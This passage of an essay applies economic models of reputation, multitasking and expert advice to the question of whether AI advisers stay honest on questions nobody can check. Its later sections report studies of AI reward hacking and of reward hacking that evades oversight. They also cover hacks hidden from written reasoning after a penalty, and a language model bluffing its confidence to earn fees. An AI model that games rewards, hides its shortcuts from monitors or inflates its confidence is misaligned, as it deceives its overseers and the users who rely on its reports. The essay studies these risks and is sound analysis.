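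Forgiveness can make deception much more attractive to an adviser. With v at 1 and δ at 0.9, a permanent loss of trust reduces the adviser's payoff by 9. If the principal relents after three periods, the reduction is only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, and the adviser gains by deceiving whenever the temptation is larger than that, even if discovery is certain. A company whose staff have come to depend on one AI system will probably relent sooner than it expects to.

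### Whether a lie about the dam costs the pump business

An adviser may earn most of its income from checkable work. If it would lose all of that work after being caught in a lie about the dam, it has a reason to be honest about the dam even though that claim is uncheckable. Whether it would lose the work depends on how far a bad reputation spreads.

Economists worked this out for government debt. A government that defaults on foreign loans faces few direct penalties, so it might repay because it wants to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff argued that this reason is not enough if a defaulting government can keep its money and invest it abroad at the market rate. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, reply that governments have other relationships that depend on trust. Misconduct in one relationship damages trust only in that relationship if the government has a *partial reputation*,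 but damages trust in the others as well if it has a *general reputation*.

Cole and Kehoe give the example of Peru, where in 1985 the new president, Alan García, limited debt payments to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated in the same period. Cole and Kehoe think investors concluded that a government that broke those contracts would not respect their property either. In 1987 García planned to nationalise the banks.

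*Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997) models two types of government. An honest government hates to break any contract, and an ordinary one keeps its contracts only when it gains by doing so. If bankers and workers see the government break a contract with either group, they know it is not honest and stop dealing with it. An ordinary government therefore keeps its contracts with both groups or breaks them with both. A second loan just like the first adds no security, because it doubles the gain from default along with the loss. Loans are more secure when the government also has what the paper calls "relationships with enduring benefits," such as yearly taxes on oil wells or shops that it could seize but does better to leave alone.

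Suppose an adviser earns 1 per period from checkable work and 0.1 from uncheckable work, δ is 0.9, and a lie on an uncheckable question has a 50 percent chance of being discovered. By the same reasoning, the adviser resists temptations up to 0.45 if its reputation is partial and up to 4.95, eleven times as much, if its reputation is general. Asking more pump questions would help keep the adviser honest about the dam more than asking more dam questions, which would mostly add new opportunities to lie.

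This may not work so well for advice. In Cole and Kehoe's model, the government keeps all its contracts or none because everyone sees a default. But an adviser can lie to the company about the dam, where the lie will probably stay hidden, and keep giving accurate answers about the pumps. A general reputation gives the adviser more to lose if the lie is discovered, but it doesn't make discovery more likely. If d is zero, the limit is zero however much checkable work is at risk.

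The company may also have no reason to take the checkable work away from an adviser it has caught lying. If its staff verify every answer about the pumps, the adviser is still useful for those questions, and dropping it would hurt both sides. The adviser risks losing checkable work only to the extent that the work depends on trust, for instance because the staff have stopped checking most of it.

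How far a bad reputation spreads also depends on what kinds of adviser the principal thinks possible. Cole and Kehoe find spillover because some governments might be honest in all their dealings, and they note that other kinds of uncertainty would produce none. If the board thinks its adviser may be careful only about what can be measured, then catching it in a lie about the dam gives the board little reason to doubt its pump readings.

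### When an honest answer looks dishonest

So far only strategic advisers have distorted their reports. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that the prospect of future trust can make a good adviser lie too. His adviser is either good, meaning that she wants exactly what the decision maker wants, or biased towards one action whatever the facts. The good adviser cares about her reputation only because she wants her advice to influence the next decision.

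In this version of the dam example, the board knows that a biased adviser would always call the dam sound. The board thinks the dam is equally likely to be sound or weak, and the adviser equally likely to be good or biased. A good adviser's reading of the evidence is right 90 percent of the time. If she reports it truthfully, a report of "weak" lowers the board's estimate of the chance that the dam is sound from 50 percent to 10 percent. A report of "sound" raises it only to 63 percent, because a biased adviser would have said that anyway.

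| Report | What the board later learns | Belief that the adviser is good (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | Anything, or nothing | 100% |
| "Sound" | The dam is sound | 47% |
| "Sound" | Nothing | 33% |
| "Sound" | The dam is weak | 9% |

The good adviser loses trust when she says "sound", even if she is proved right, and she loses more if nobody ever finds out whether she was right. Saying "weak" clears her of bias even if the report turns out to be false. If she expects to advise on more important decisions later, she may therefore call a sound dam weak, and the company will spend $10 million unnecessarily.

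Morris proves that if the good adviser cares enough about future decisions, no informative equilibrium exists. She says "weak" so often that the board learns nothing from either answer. Reputation still restrains biased advisers and helps the principal identify them, and Morris finds that either benefit may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters. But if a board treats every convenient answer as a sign of bias, good advisers will learn to give inconvenient answers instead.

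*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) describes a similar trap. Each period, a firm privately learns whether high quality will be cheap or expensive to produce, then announces what it will deliver. Customers can see whether it kept its word in the past. An honest firm always keeps its word, while an opportunistic one keeps it when doing so is profitable.

Unlike a firm known for always delivering high quality, a firm known for keeping its word can announce low quality when production is expensive without damaging its reputation. In the paper's example, if production is cheap 70 percent of the time, a patient firm with a reputation for high quality may average only 0.4 per period, while a reputation for honesty can guarantee it nearly 0.7. This flexibility makes being trusted more valuable, so honesty is easier to sustain.

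But the guarantee holds only if customers think that the firm occasionally has no choice about what it delivers, so that even an honest firm must sometimes promise high quality. Otherwise customers may take such a promise as a sign of a dishonest firm. Honest firms then stop making it, customers never learn that they would have kept it, and the firm can end up earning nothing. The guarantee also requires customers to get some evidence of whether each promise was kept. Fudenberg and colleagues explain how an adviser can profit from a reputation for honesty on checkable statements, but they give no reason to expect the same honesty where nobody can see the outcome.

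### Agent Garbo

During the Second World War, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol worked for MI5, the British security service, under the codename Garbo, while German intelligence believed he was running a spy network for it in Britain. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents and wrote the Germans 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each. MI5's priority from the beginning was to build German trust that the Allies could later use for military deception.

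In November 1942 one of the letters reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true and pointed to the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans regretted the delay and told Pujol that his "last reports were magnificent."

MI5 repeated the method on a larger scale before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944. An extract from *GARBO* (Thames & Hudson, 2026), by Mark Dunton of Britain's National Archives, describes how Garbo got permission to warn the Germans just before the invasion, too late to make any military difference. He told them to expect an urgent message at three in the morning. The German radio operator was not on air, so the warning arrived even later, and Garbo complained bitterly about the negligence. German intelligence then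 considered him even more reliable.

On 9 June Garbo sent the message that all this had prepared the way for. He reported that Normandy was, in the words quoted by The Local, "a large scale diversionary operation" and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, much further north. An American army group under General Patton was supposedly waiting in south-east England to make that attack, but its eleven divisions did not exist. On 8 June the German High Command had ordered reinforcements to Normandy, including an SS armoured division. Garbo's report reached Hitler, and the units halted. MI5 writes that the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August.

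This is close to the enemy in Sobel's model, who behaves like a friend until one decision matters more to him than everything that could follow. Sobel's adviser earns credibility by providing information that is both accurate and valuable, but MI5 built Garbo's credibility with the Germans partly through an accurate convoy report that arrived too late to be useful. The Germans would have done better to judge him only on reports that reached them in time to act on.

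The aftermath doesn't fit the model. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern, in which an adviser builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it. Garbo's reputation instead rose. On 29 July he learned that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross, and his network went on misleading the Germans after Pujol went into hiding that September. The Germans never discovered the deception. The absence of an attack at Calais did not prove his report false, because the Allies could have changed their plans. In the honesty condition, d was therefore close to zero, so Garbo could keep his credibility after telling the largest lie of his career.

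His record was also much worse than that of Sobel's enemy. He invented most of his reports, some of them badly. Before he had set foot in Britain, he reported that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and his controllers apparently knew too little about Glasgow to notice the mistake. They had a few confirmed reports and a great deal of material they could not check, and they seem to have trusted that material because of the confirmed reports.

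It is hard to say how much of the effect was due to Garbo's reputation. Hitler had long thought Calais the most likely target, and other double agents supported the story. According to Andrew's *MI5 in World War II*, MI5 told Churchill four weeks after the landings that the Germans had held back divisions because of a possible threat to the Calais area. The passage he quotes doesn't name any agent. British codebreakers were also reading messages between the German spy chiefs in Madrid and Berlin, which gave MI5 help that few dishonest advisers can count on.

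Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake, distrusting its own spies. Anthony Blunt, an MI5 officer secretly working for Moscow, passed on so much material that his superiors there found it too good to be true. In 1943 they concluded that he and the other members of the Cambridge Five, a group of British spies for the Soviet Union, must be part of a British deception like the one that employed Garbo. Andrew writes that Moscow did not accept the reports as genuine until a few months before D-Day.

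## What happens when only measurable work is rewarded

Garbo and the enemy in Sobel's model both set out to deceive. But an adviser with no wish to deceive can also give bad answers to uncheckable questions because it puts too little effort into them. Reading a pump's meter and assessing an old dam both take work, and the water company can check only the meter reading. Economists call this the *multitask problem*. An agent (here the adviser) does several tasks for a principal (the water company), which can measure and reward only some of them, and those rewards distort how the agent divides its effort.

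*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of the problem. It begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and prefer a fixed salary.

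### An engineer with two jobs

In the main version of the model, the agent divides its time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The burden of the work depends only on the total hours. Up to some number of hours, the agent doesn't mind working and needs no extra pay. Past that point, each hour is more unpleasant than the last. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured results.

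Suppose the water company's adviser is a human engineer who is willing to work 25 hours a week for his salary. Working x hours beyond that is as unpleasant to him as losing x² dollars. The company gets 600√t dollars of value from t hours of his work on checkable questions about pumps, and 800√t dollars from t hours on the dam.

On a fixed salary he has no reason to prefer either task, so he divides his time as the company asks. The best division is 9 hours on the pumps and 16 on the dam. Now the company offers him $22 for each hour's worth of correct answers about pumps. An hour on the dam earns him nothing extra, so he stops working on it. He also works 11 extra hours, stopping when the bonus no longer makes up for the effort of one more hour.

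| | Fixed salary | Bonus of $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on pumps | 9 | 36 |
| Hours on the dam | 16 | 0 |
| Value of pump work | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| Value of dam work | $3,200 | $0 |
| Burden of extra hours on the engineer | $0 | $121 |
| Net value to company and engineer together | $5,000 | $3,479 |

The measured output has doubled, so a manager who saw only that row would call the bonus a success.

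A smaller bonus doesn't help. Even at one cent an hour, the engineer would drop the dam and work no longer than before, so the total would fall to about $3,000. The best bonus, about $44 an hour, raises the total to $3,629, still far below what the fixed salary achieves. If the dam work were worth half as much, the fixed salary would yield $3,606, slightly less than the best bonus. Fixed pay is best when the neglected task matters enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for jobs that are worthless without the unmeasured part, and their result holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

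"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and such bonuses are normal in commercial construction. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while a homeowner who paid for speed would probably get fast but poor work.

In the American fast-food industry, a franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by pointing out that the franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason not to run it down to raise this month's sales. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since people who buy franchises may differ from people who take salaried jobs.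 The water company could in principle make its adviser's developer liable for the dam in the same way, but a developer that makes $50,000 a year from the contract can't pay for a $200 million collapse.

### Reputation as a bonus

An adviser that receives no bonus still has something to gain from a good record, because clients give more work to advisers they think able. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, analyze this kind of reward. In the simplest case, performance is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows the agent's talent, including the agent. Employers see today's performance, estimate the talent behind it and set tomorrow's pay accordingly, so the agent works harder today in order to look talented. For each unit of extra effort, the agent gains

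δ × (variance of talent) / (variance of talent + variance of luck)

Effort brings almost no reward if luck accounts for most of the result, because employers learn little from it, and no reward at all if employers can observe nothing.

The same reasoning applies to two tasks that depend on the same talent. Suppose δ is 0.9 and talent has a variance of 1. Luck has a variance of 0.25 in the pump work, where staff check everything, and 9 in the dam work, where outsiders form only a vague impression.

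| | Reward for effort on pumps | Reward for effort on the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser does only that task | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Adviser does both | 0.70 | 0.02 |

An adviser with both tasks gains about 36 times as much from effort on the pumps as from effort on the dam. Its clear record on the pumps also makes the dam work matter less to its reputation, because clients who already know how able it is pay little attention to a vague impression of its work on the dam. Better checking of the pump answers would widen the gap. So even an adviser that would never lie has good reason, if it cares about its reputation, to double-check the pump readings and skim the dam's inspection records.

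Reputation can also protect work that a bonus would lead people to neglect. *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) gives the example of a hospital that can pay doctors for the number of patients they treat but cannot write the quality of treatment into a contract. Other doctors can often see that quality, so a doctor who wants to be hired elsewhere has a reason to maintain it. For the dam, this suggests asking whether other engineers could judge how carefully the adviser worked, even though none of them could say whether its conclusion was right. If they could, and future clients listened to them, the adviser would have a reason to be careful. This wouldn't help with fuzzy questions on which the experts' own judgement is systematically flawed.

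In Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula, the best bonus for the measured task falls by as much as the reputational reward for that task rises. If a good pump record already wins the adviser new clients, the company should pay less for pump answers than it otherwise would. A single client can't control the reputational reward, which depends on what everyone else notices.

Agents may respond by choosing what to be known for. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that an official can build a career around a mission other than the socially desirable one, and may not benefit from balancing several goals. For example, a tax collector can raise a lot of revenue by methods that annoy taxpayers. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, find that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders aren't sure which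 missions an agency is pursuing.

### Whether honesty competes with anything

In these models, effort on one task leaves less time for another. The same applies to an AI adviser to the extent that its time or computing power is limited. But honesty doesn't obviously involve this trade-off, because once the adviser has formed an opinion about the dam, writing "weak" takes no longer than writing "sound". Honesty may also be a single disposition that governs both kinds of answer, in which case strengthening it in answers about the pumps would also strengthen it in answers about the dam.

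Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for this. What matters is whether work on one task makes the other more burdensome or less. Suppose an adviser puts effort a into checkable questions and b into uncheckable ones, at a cost of ½a² + ½b² + γab. If γ is positive, the tasks compete. If it is negative, each makes the other easier, as a habit of looking things up might. Suppose also that professional pride makes each unit of effort on uncheckable questions worth 1 to the adviser. Then b, the effort on uncheckable questions, is:

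| Reward per unit of effort on checkable questions | Tasks compete (γ = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (γ = 0) | Tasks help each other (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

Raising the reward for checkable work from 1 to 2 eliminates effort on uncheckable work when the two tasks compete, but increases that effort by a third when they help each other. If each unit of effort on either task is worth 2 to the principal and measurement is perfect, the best reward is 1 when the tasks compete, 2 when they are independent and 3 when they help each other. A principal who doesn't know the sign of γ, and so whether the tasks compete or help each other, can't tell whether to raise the reward or cut it.

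The truth is probably a mixture, because a good answer about the dam requires both care and candour. Care takes time away from the pump work, but candour may carry over from one task to the other. Rewarding accurate pump answers could therefore produce a dam report that is sincere but based on only ten minutes' thought.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking questions that look uncheckable to the adviser but whose answers the researcher knows. The researcher would raise the reward for accuracy on checkable questions and see whether answers to the seemingly uncheckable ones got better or worse. If they got worse, the researcher would next give the adviser more time or computing power. If the answers then recovered, that would suggest the tasks had been competing for effort. If the adviser did the analysis properly and still misreported the result, the problem would be a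 lack of candour.

Observing that the same AI systems behave badly on many tasks is weaker evidence. *Why do models task game* suggests that a general propensity to bullshit may make rates of bad behaviour correlate across tasks, but notes that the correlation may have another cause, such as each developer's priorities. A developer that cared about honesty could have trained its models to be honest on each kind of task separately.

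*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment on *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. After a model was trained to do this on tasks where it caused minor harm, its rate of successful hacking on tasks where it caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. When the training included only tasks without oversight, the rate of hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes such spillover more likely. Still, the results are what one would expect if a single disposition governed hacking in both the training and the test tasks.

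The experiment shows bad conduct spreading, but good conduct may not spread as easily. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The warning in the title is reasonable, since a system that cheats when little is at stake will probably cheat when more is. But Sobel's enemy never cheats on small questions, so finding no low-stakes cheating is much less informative than finding some. Whether rewarding good conduct on checkable tasks makes an AI system honest in general depends on how its training generalises.

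Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to a trait becoming more common during training. The method could be used to test whether an increase in honest answers on uncheckable tasks came from rewards on checkable ones or from some other part of the training.

### A penalty on written reasoning

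Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

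Over the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent, so anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving.

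If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but the 61 percent fall made the change in its behaviour look far better than it was.

In a comparable run with no visible reasoning to penalize, such language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because ordinary rewards for high scores could have produced that anyway.

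Training pressure improved something visible while something less visible got worse, as in the multitask model. But the mechanism differs. The engineer stopped working on the dam because the pumps took up his time, whereas the AI model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning without taking time from honest work. The engineer's pump answers also became more valuable, while the AI model's cleaner reasoning became a worse guide to what it was doing. A closer parallel is a South Carolina teacher, mentioned in a footnote by Holmstrom and Milgrom, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test.

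The damage also extends beyond the tasks in the run. When nobody can verify a claim, written reasoning is one of the few things that can help an overseer judge it. A penalty that makes this reasoning less candid lowers the detection probability d for every later lie.

### What the company can change

The company could weaken the reward for measured work. For the engineer this means a fixed salary, and the company would lose half the value of his pump work. A fixed salary also relies on the 25 hours he works willingly, since an agent who did nothing without a bonus would do nothing for the dam either. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that restricting competing activities can partly replace a reward, so the company might bar him from pump work on certain days. It still couldn't see how hard he was thinking about the dam. With an AI system, training less on checkable answers would probably produce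 a less able adviser.

Another option is separate advisers for the pumps and the dam. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, the best arrangement gives one agent the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other agent the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload. This is true even if the two agents start out identical. Separation also helps when the reward is reputation. In the example above, an adviser that works only on the dam gains 0.09 from each unit of effort there, compared with 0.02 for one that also works on the pumps.

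The drawback of separating the tasks is that the dam adviser no longer has any pump business to lose if someone catches it lying. The board would also have no checked record by which to judge the adviser's ability. And sometimes the tasks can't be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede this about speed and quality on a production line. Similarly, a single report on the dam will often mix readings that staff can verify with judgements they can't.

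Better measurement addresses the cause of the problem. If the company could judge the dam work well, it could reward both tasks and safely pay more for the pumps too. Checking the dam itself would require drilling and a year's delay, but occasional audits of similar questions might give the adviser some reason to take care over all of them. For AI systems, researchers are also looking for signs of misconduct inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, and reports that they pick up a clear signal accompanying reward hacking.

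Any new measure risks the problem that Google ran into. If developers train a model not to set off a probe, the model may learn to hack without setting it off. They can avoid this by using the probe only to monitor the model and never to reward or penalise it during training, which is how Google says it treats written reasoning. But then the probe doesn't directly make the model more careful or more honest. Developers can use it only to detect a problem, and they have to find another way to fix it.

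## Advice that decides whether it will be checked

So far the detection probability d has depended on the question: it is high for a pump reading and low for the dam. It can also depend on the answer. If the board acts on a report that the dam is sound, time will show whether the report was right, but a report that the dam is weak won't be tested this way. An adviser that chooses its answer may therefore also be choosing whether any evidence about that answer will appear.

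### Advising against

Sarah advises Jamal not to invest in a start-up. If the firm never finds funding, Jamal can't learn whether it would have made money. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) opens with this example and adds a film critic who puts readers off a film and a referee who gets a paper rejected. An AI system that screens research proposals is in the same position as the referee.

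Their expert has no stake in the decision and only wants to look able. Suppose an able analyst reads a firm's prospects correctly 90 percent of the time and a less able one 60 percent, and investors think Sarah is equally likely to be either. They give the start-up a 30 percent chance of success. Sarah's analysis is favourable, which raises her own estimate to 56 percent. If investors take her at her word, she can expect the following:

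| What Sarah says | What investors learn later | Expected belief that she is able (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" | Whether the firm succeeds | 42.5% |
| "Don't invest" | Nothing | 55% |
| "Don't invest" | Whether the firm would have succeeded | 37.5% |

Sarah would tell the truth if investors were going to learn the outcome whatever she advised. But advising "don't invest" keeps the outcome hidden, so investors judge her by whether she agreed with what they already thought. With the same figures, if a board thinks its dam is 70 percent likely to be weak, an adviser whose evidence indicates that the dam is sound would do better to call it weak.

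A good reputation can make this worse. Suppose a few bold investors will fund the firm if its chance of success is at least 13 percent. Sarah's "no" lowers that chance to 12.5 percent, so the firm gets nothing. A "no" from an analyst who investors think is only 40 percent likely to be skilled lowers it to 14.3 percent. The firm then gets its money, the outcome becomes known, and this analyst does best by being honest. Camara and Dupuis call this the Guru Effect.

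*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026) also finds that, under a mild condition, experts become more cautious about recommending a risky option as their reputation grows. It proposes a bonus paid only when a risky recommendation succeeds, which a principal can set to get as much experimentation as it wants. This would suit a start-up fund but would be a bad idea for the dam, because an adviser who recommended a dam that failed in its twentieth year would already have earned a bonus in each of the first nineteen.

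### Leaving out the condition

An adviser can also avoid being tested when he recommends action. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) compares simple advice ("take this treatment") with conditional advice ("take it if you develop these symptoms"). Only a competent expert can name a condition that matters, but the client doesn't know which conditions matter, so she can't blame him for leaving one out.

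Suppose the treatment is right for half of all patients. A competent expert's condition makes the advice right 90 percent of the time, while an incompetent expert's condition is useless and leaves it at 50 percent. The client thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her expert is competent, and the expert doesn't know whether he is. Simple advice is right half the time whoever gives it, so her belief that he is competent stays at 25 percent. Conditional advice is right 60 percent of the time on average, and her belief rises to 37.5 percent if it is right and falls to about 6 percent if it is wrong.

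If she rehires him only when her belief is at least 25 percent, simple advice guarantees him the job and conditional advice risks it. This expert has no bias and wants his client to do well, but he will give the better, conditional advice only if he values the job less than a quarter as much as a correct decision.

The client can remove the risk by changing her threshold. If she would rehire him even at 6 percent, he keeps the job either way. Davies notes that a threshold he can't reach would work too. On these numbers 30 percent would be better still, because he would then certainly lose the job if he gave simple advice. The water company's board could similarly ask under what conditions the dam would fail, and make clear that one wrong answer won't end the contract.

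### The Confidence Game

Sarah and the medical expert want only to look good or to help. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI adviser that also earns a fee whenever the user gives it work.

The user has a series of tasks, such as features to add to a program, each worth 1 to her when finished. She can do a task herself, which takes effort worth 0.5 and always succeeds, or pay the adviser 0.1 to try. Before she decides, the adviser privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85 percent chance of success) or hard (15 percent), and reports high or low confidence. She sees whether the adviser can do the task only if she delegates it, and she pays the fee even if it fails. She should therefore delegate whenever the chance of success is above 60 percent.

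The adviser is either honest or strategic and, separately, either able or less able. An able adviser finds 80 percent of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20 percent easy. The user therefore updates two beliefs, and a single report can move them in opposite directions. Suppose she starts at 50 percent on both and expects every strategic adviser to claim high confidence. A low-confidence report then proves that the adviser is honest but lowers her belief that the adviser is able from 50 to 20 percent.

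Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck. A strategic adviser with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing.

How much the adviser exaggerates depends on how much it would lose from a failure. Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds, where the second can represent all later dealings.

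- If the user starts 90 percent sure that the adviser is honest and 90 percent sure that it is able, her trust survives a failure. A strategic adviser then claims high confidence on every hard task, however patient it is.
- If she starts at even odds, one failure ends her trust. A bluff earns the fee now and has an 85 percent chance of losing the next one, so the adviser always bluffs if future business is worth less than about 1.18 times the current fee. If it is worth more, the adviser bluffs on about 65 percent of hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because failures would then look like bad luck again and bluffing would cost nothing.
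- In a narrow range of beliefs, the user stops trusting the adviser after any high report that she acts on, even if the task succeeds. The adviser then always bluffs only if the current fee is worth more than the next.
- If she thinks the adviser is too likely to be bluffing, she does everything herself and its reports make no difference.

Under-reporting, or claiming low confidence on an easy task, is rarer than over-reporting. It benefits an adviser only if the user thinks a task is at least as likely to be easy after a low report as after a high one. Honest advisers always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic advisers can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user thinks most advisers are strategic. Even then, strategic advisers also over-report on some hard tasks.

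### A language model in the adviser's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the adviser's part to gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it the rules, the user's beliefs about it, and its exact chance of success on the task, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. They collected 3,999 valid reports across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round.

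The model claimed high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and on 56 percent of the hard ones, which by its own estimate it would probably fail. It bluffed less often than the theory predicts for a perfectly strategic adviser. Where the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72 percent of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would believe it.

The prompt instructed the model to maximise its fees and described it as the strategic type, whose reports need not match the truth. The experiment shows how a model behaves when it has this aim, but gives little evidence of how often models have it. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. One version that described the user less fully produced bluffs on 86 percent of hard tasks.

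The researchers calculated that a user who took such reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest adviser, averaged over her possible beliefs. If honest reports would have gained her $100, she gets $32. Knowing exactly how often each type bluffs would recover about $20 of the missing $68. No user, however sophisticated, could recover the other $48, or 71 percent of the loss, because "high confidence" now covers both easy and hard tasks, and even a suspicious user can't tell which is which. These figures assume that strategic advisers always bluff in the second round, which the experiment didn't measure. They also assume that less able advisers bluff as much as able ones, although in a smaller test they bluffed somewhat less.

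A second test used real mathematics questions and let the model judge how likely it was to be right. The researchers asked for its answer and confidence once outside the game and once inside it.

| | Asked plainly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Answers that were right | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
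| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The researchers could not determine why accuracy fell. But the model's confidence also became much less predictive of which answers were right, and over half of the confidence levels it reported in the game were exactly 100 percent.

### Refusing good treatment

The user in the Confidence Game learns about her adviser by giving it work, whereas a patient offered a credence good such as knee surgery learns about her doctor by declining it. If she has the operation, the pain goes away whether or not she needed it. If she tries rest and exercise instead, a minor injury heals and a torn meniscus gets worse, so she finds out whether the doctor told the truth.

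In *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, Fong, Liu and Meng (2022) show that clients can keep an expert honest by sometimes refusing his recommendations. The expert advises one client after another, and everyone can see what he recommended, whether the client agreed and what happened to her. The 2018 version of the paper gives formulas for how often clients must refuse.

Suppose 30 percent of clients have a serious problem, which costs them $100 if untreated, and the rest have a minor one, which costs them $40. The same treatment cures both. Providing it costs the expert $60 for a serious problem and $50 for a minor one, so only serious problems are worth treating. The expert charges $100, which leaves a client with a serious problem indifferent between accepting and refusing. If the expert's δ is 0.9, clients must refuse treatment 46 percent of the time to keep him honest. Lying to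 a client with a minor problem then has a 54 percent chance of earning him $50 and a 46 percent chance of losing him future business worth $58. The expected gain and the expected loss are both about $27, so he gains nothing by lying. The refusal rate is d in the honesty condition from earlier.

But an honest expert recommends treatment only for serious problems, so every refusal wastes a treatment that was worth having. If clients stopped refusing, he would start to lie. How much treatment they waste depends on how patient he is:

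| Expert's δ | What happens | Serious problems treated | Minor problems treated | Expert's profit per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No trade | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.5 | He treats everyone for $58 | 100% | 100% | $5.00 |
| 0.9 | He is honest and charges $100 | 54% | 0% | $6.44 |
| 0.99 | He is honest and charges $100 | 96% | 0% | $11.49 |

An impatient expert would recommend the treatment to everyone at any price that covered his costs, so clients stay away. A moderately patient one gives up on honesty and treats everyone at a price equal to their average loss. He treats serious cases at a $2 loss because turning one away would end his business. Only a patient expert finds it worthwhile to be honest and accept refusals. His profit approaches but never reaches $12, the most that honest treatment could earn. If clients could tell afterwards whether they had needed the treatment, any expert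 with a δ above about 0.81 could be honest and have every client accept.

The arrangement is fragile because clients are indifferent, so they have no reason to refuse at the required rate, and the benefit of refusing goes to later clients. It also requires that clients can survive refusing. Fong and colleagues mention Farid Fata, a Michigan doctor who prescribed cancer drugs to more than 500 patients who didn't need them. Many learned the truth only after his arrest in 2013. Few people who believe they have cancer would refuse treatment to test their doctor.

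### Liability, receipts and reputation

Dulleck and colleagues tested other safeguards in a laboratory market with 936 students. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive repair, and only the seller knew which. The researchers ran the market with all sixteen combinations of four safeguards switched on or off, and each group traded for sixteen rounds. Under *liability*, sellers had to provide a repair that worked. Under *verifiability*, they could charge only for the repair they had carried out. *Reputation* let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and *competition* let them choose among four sellers.

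| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Expensive repairs needed but not provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | 81% | Ruled out |

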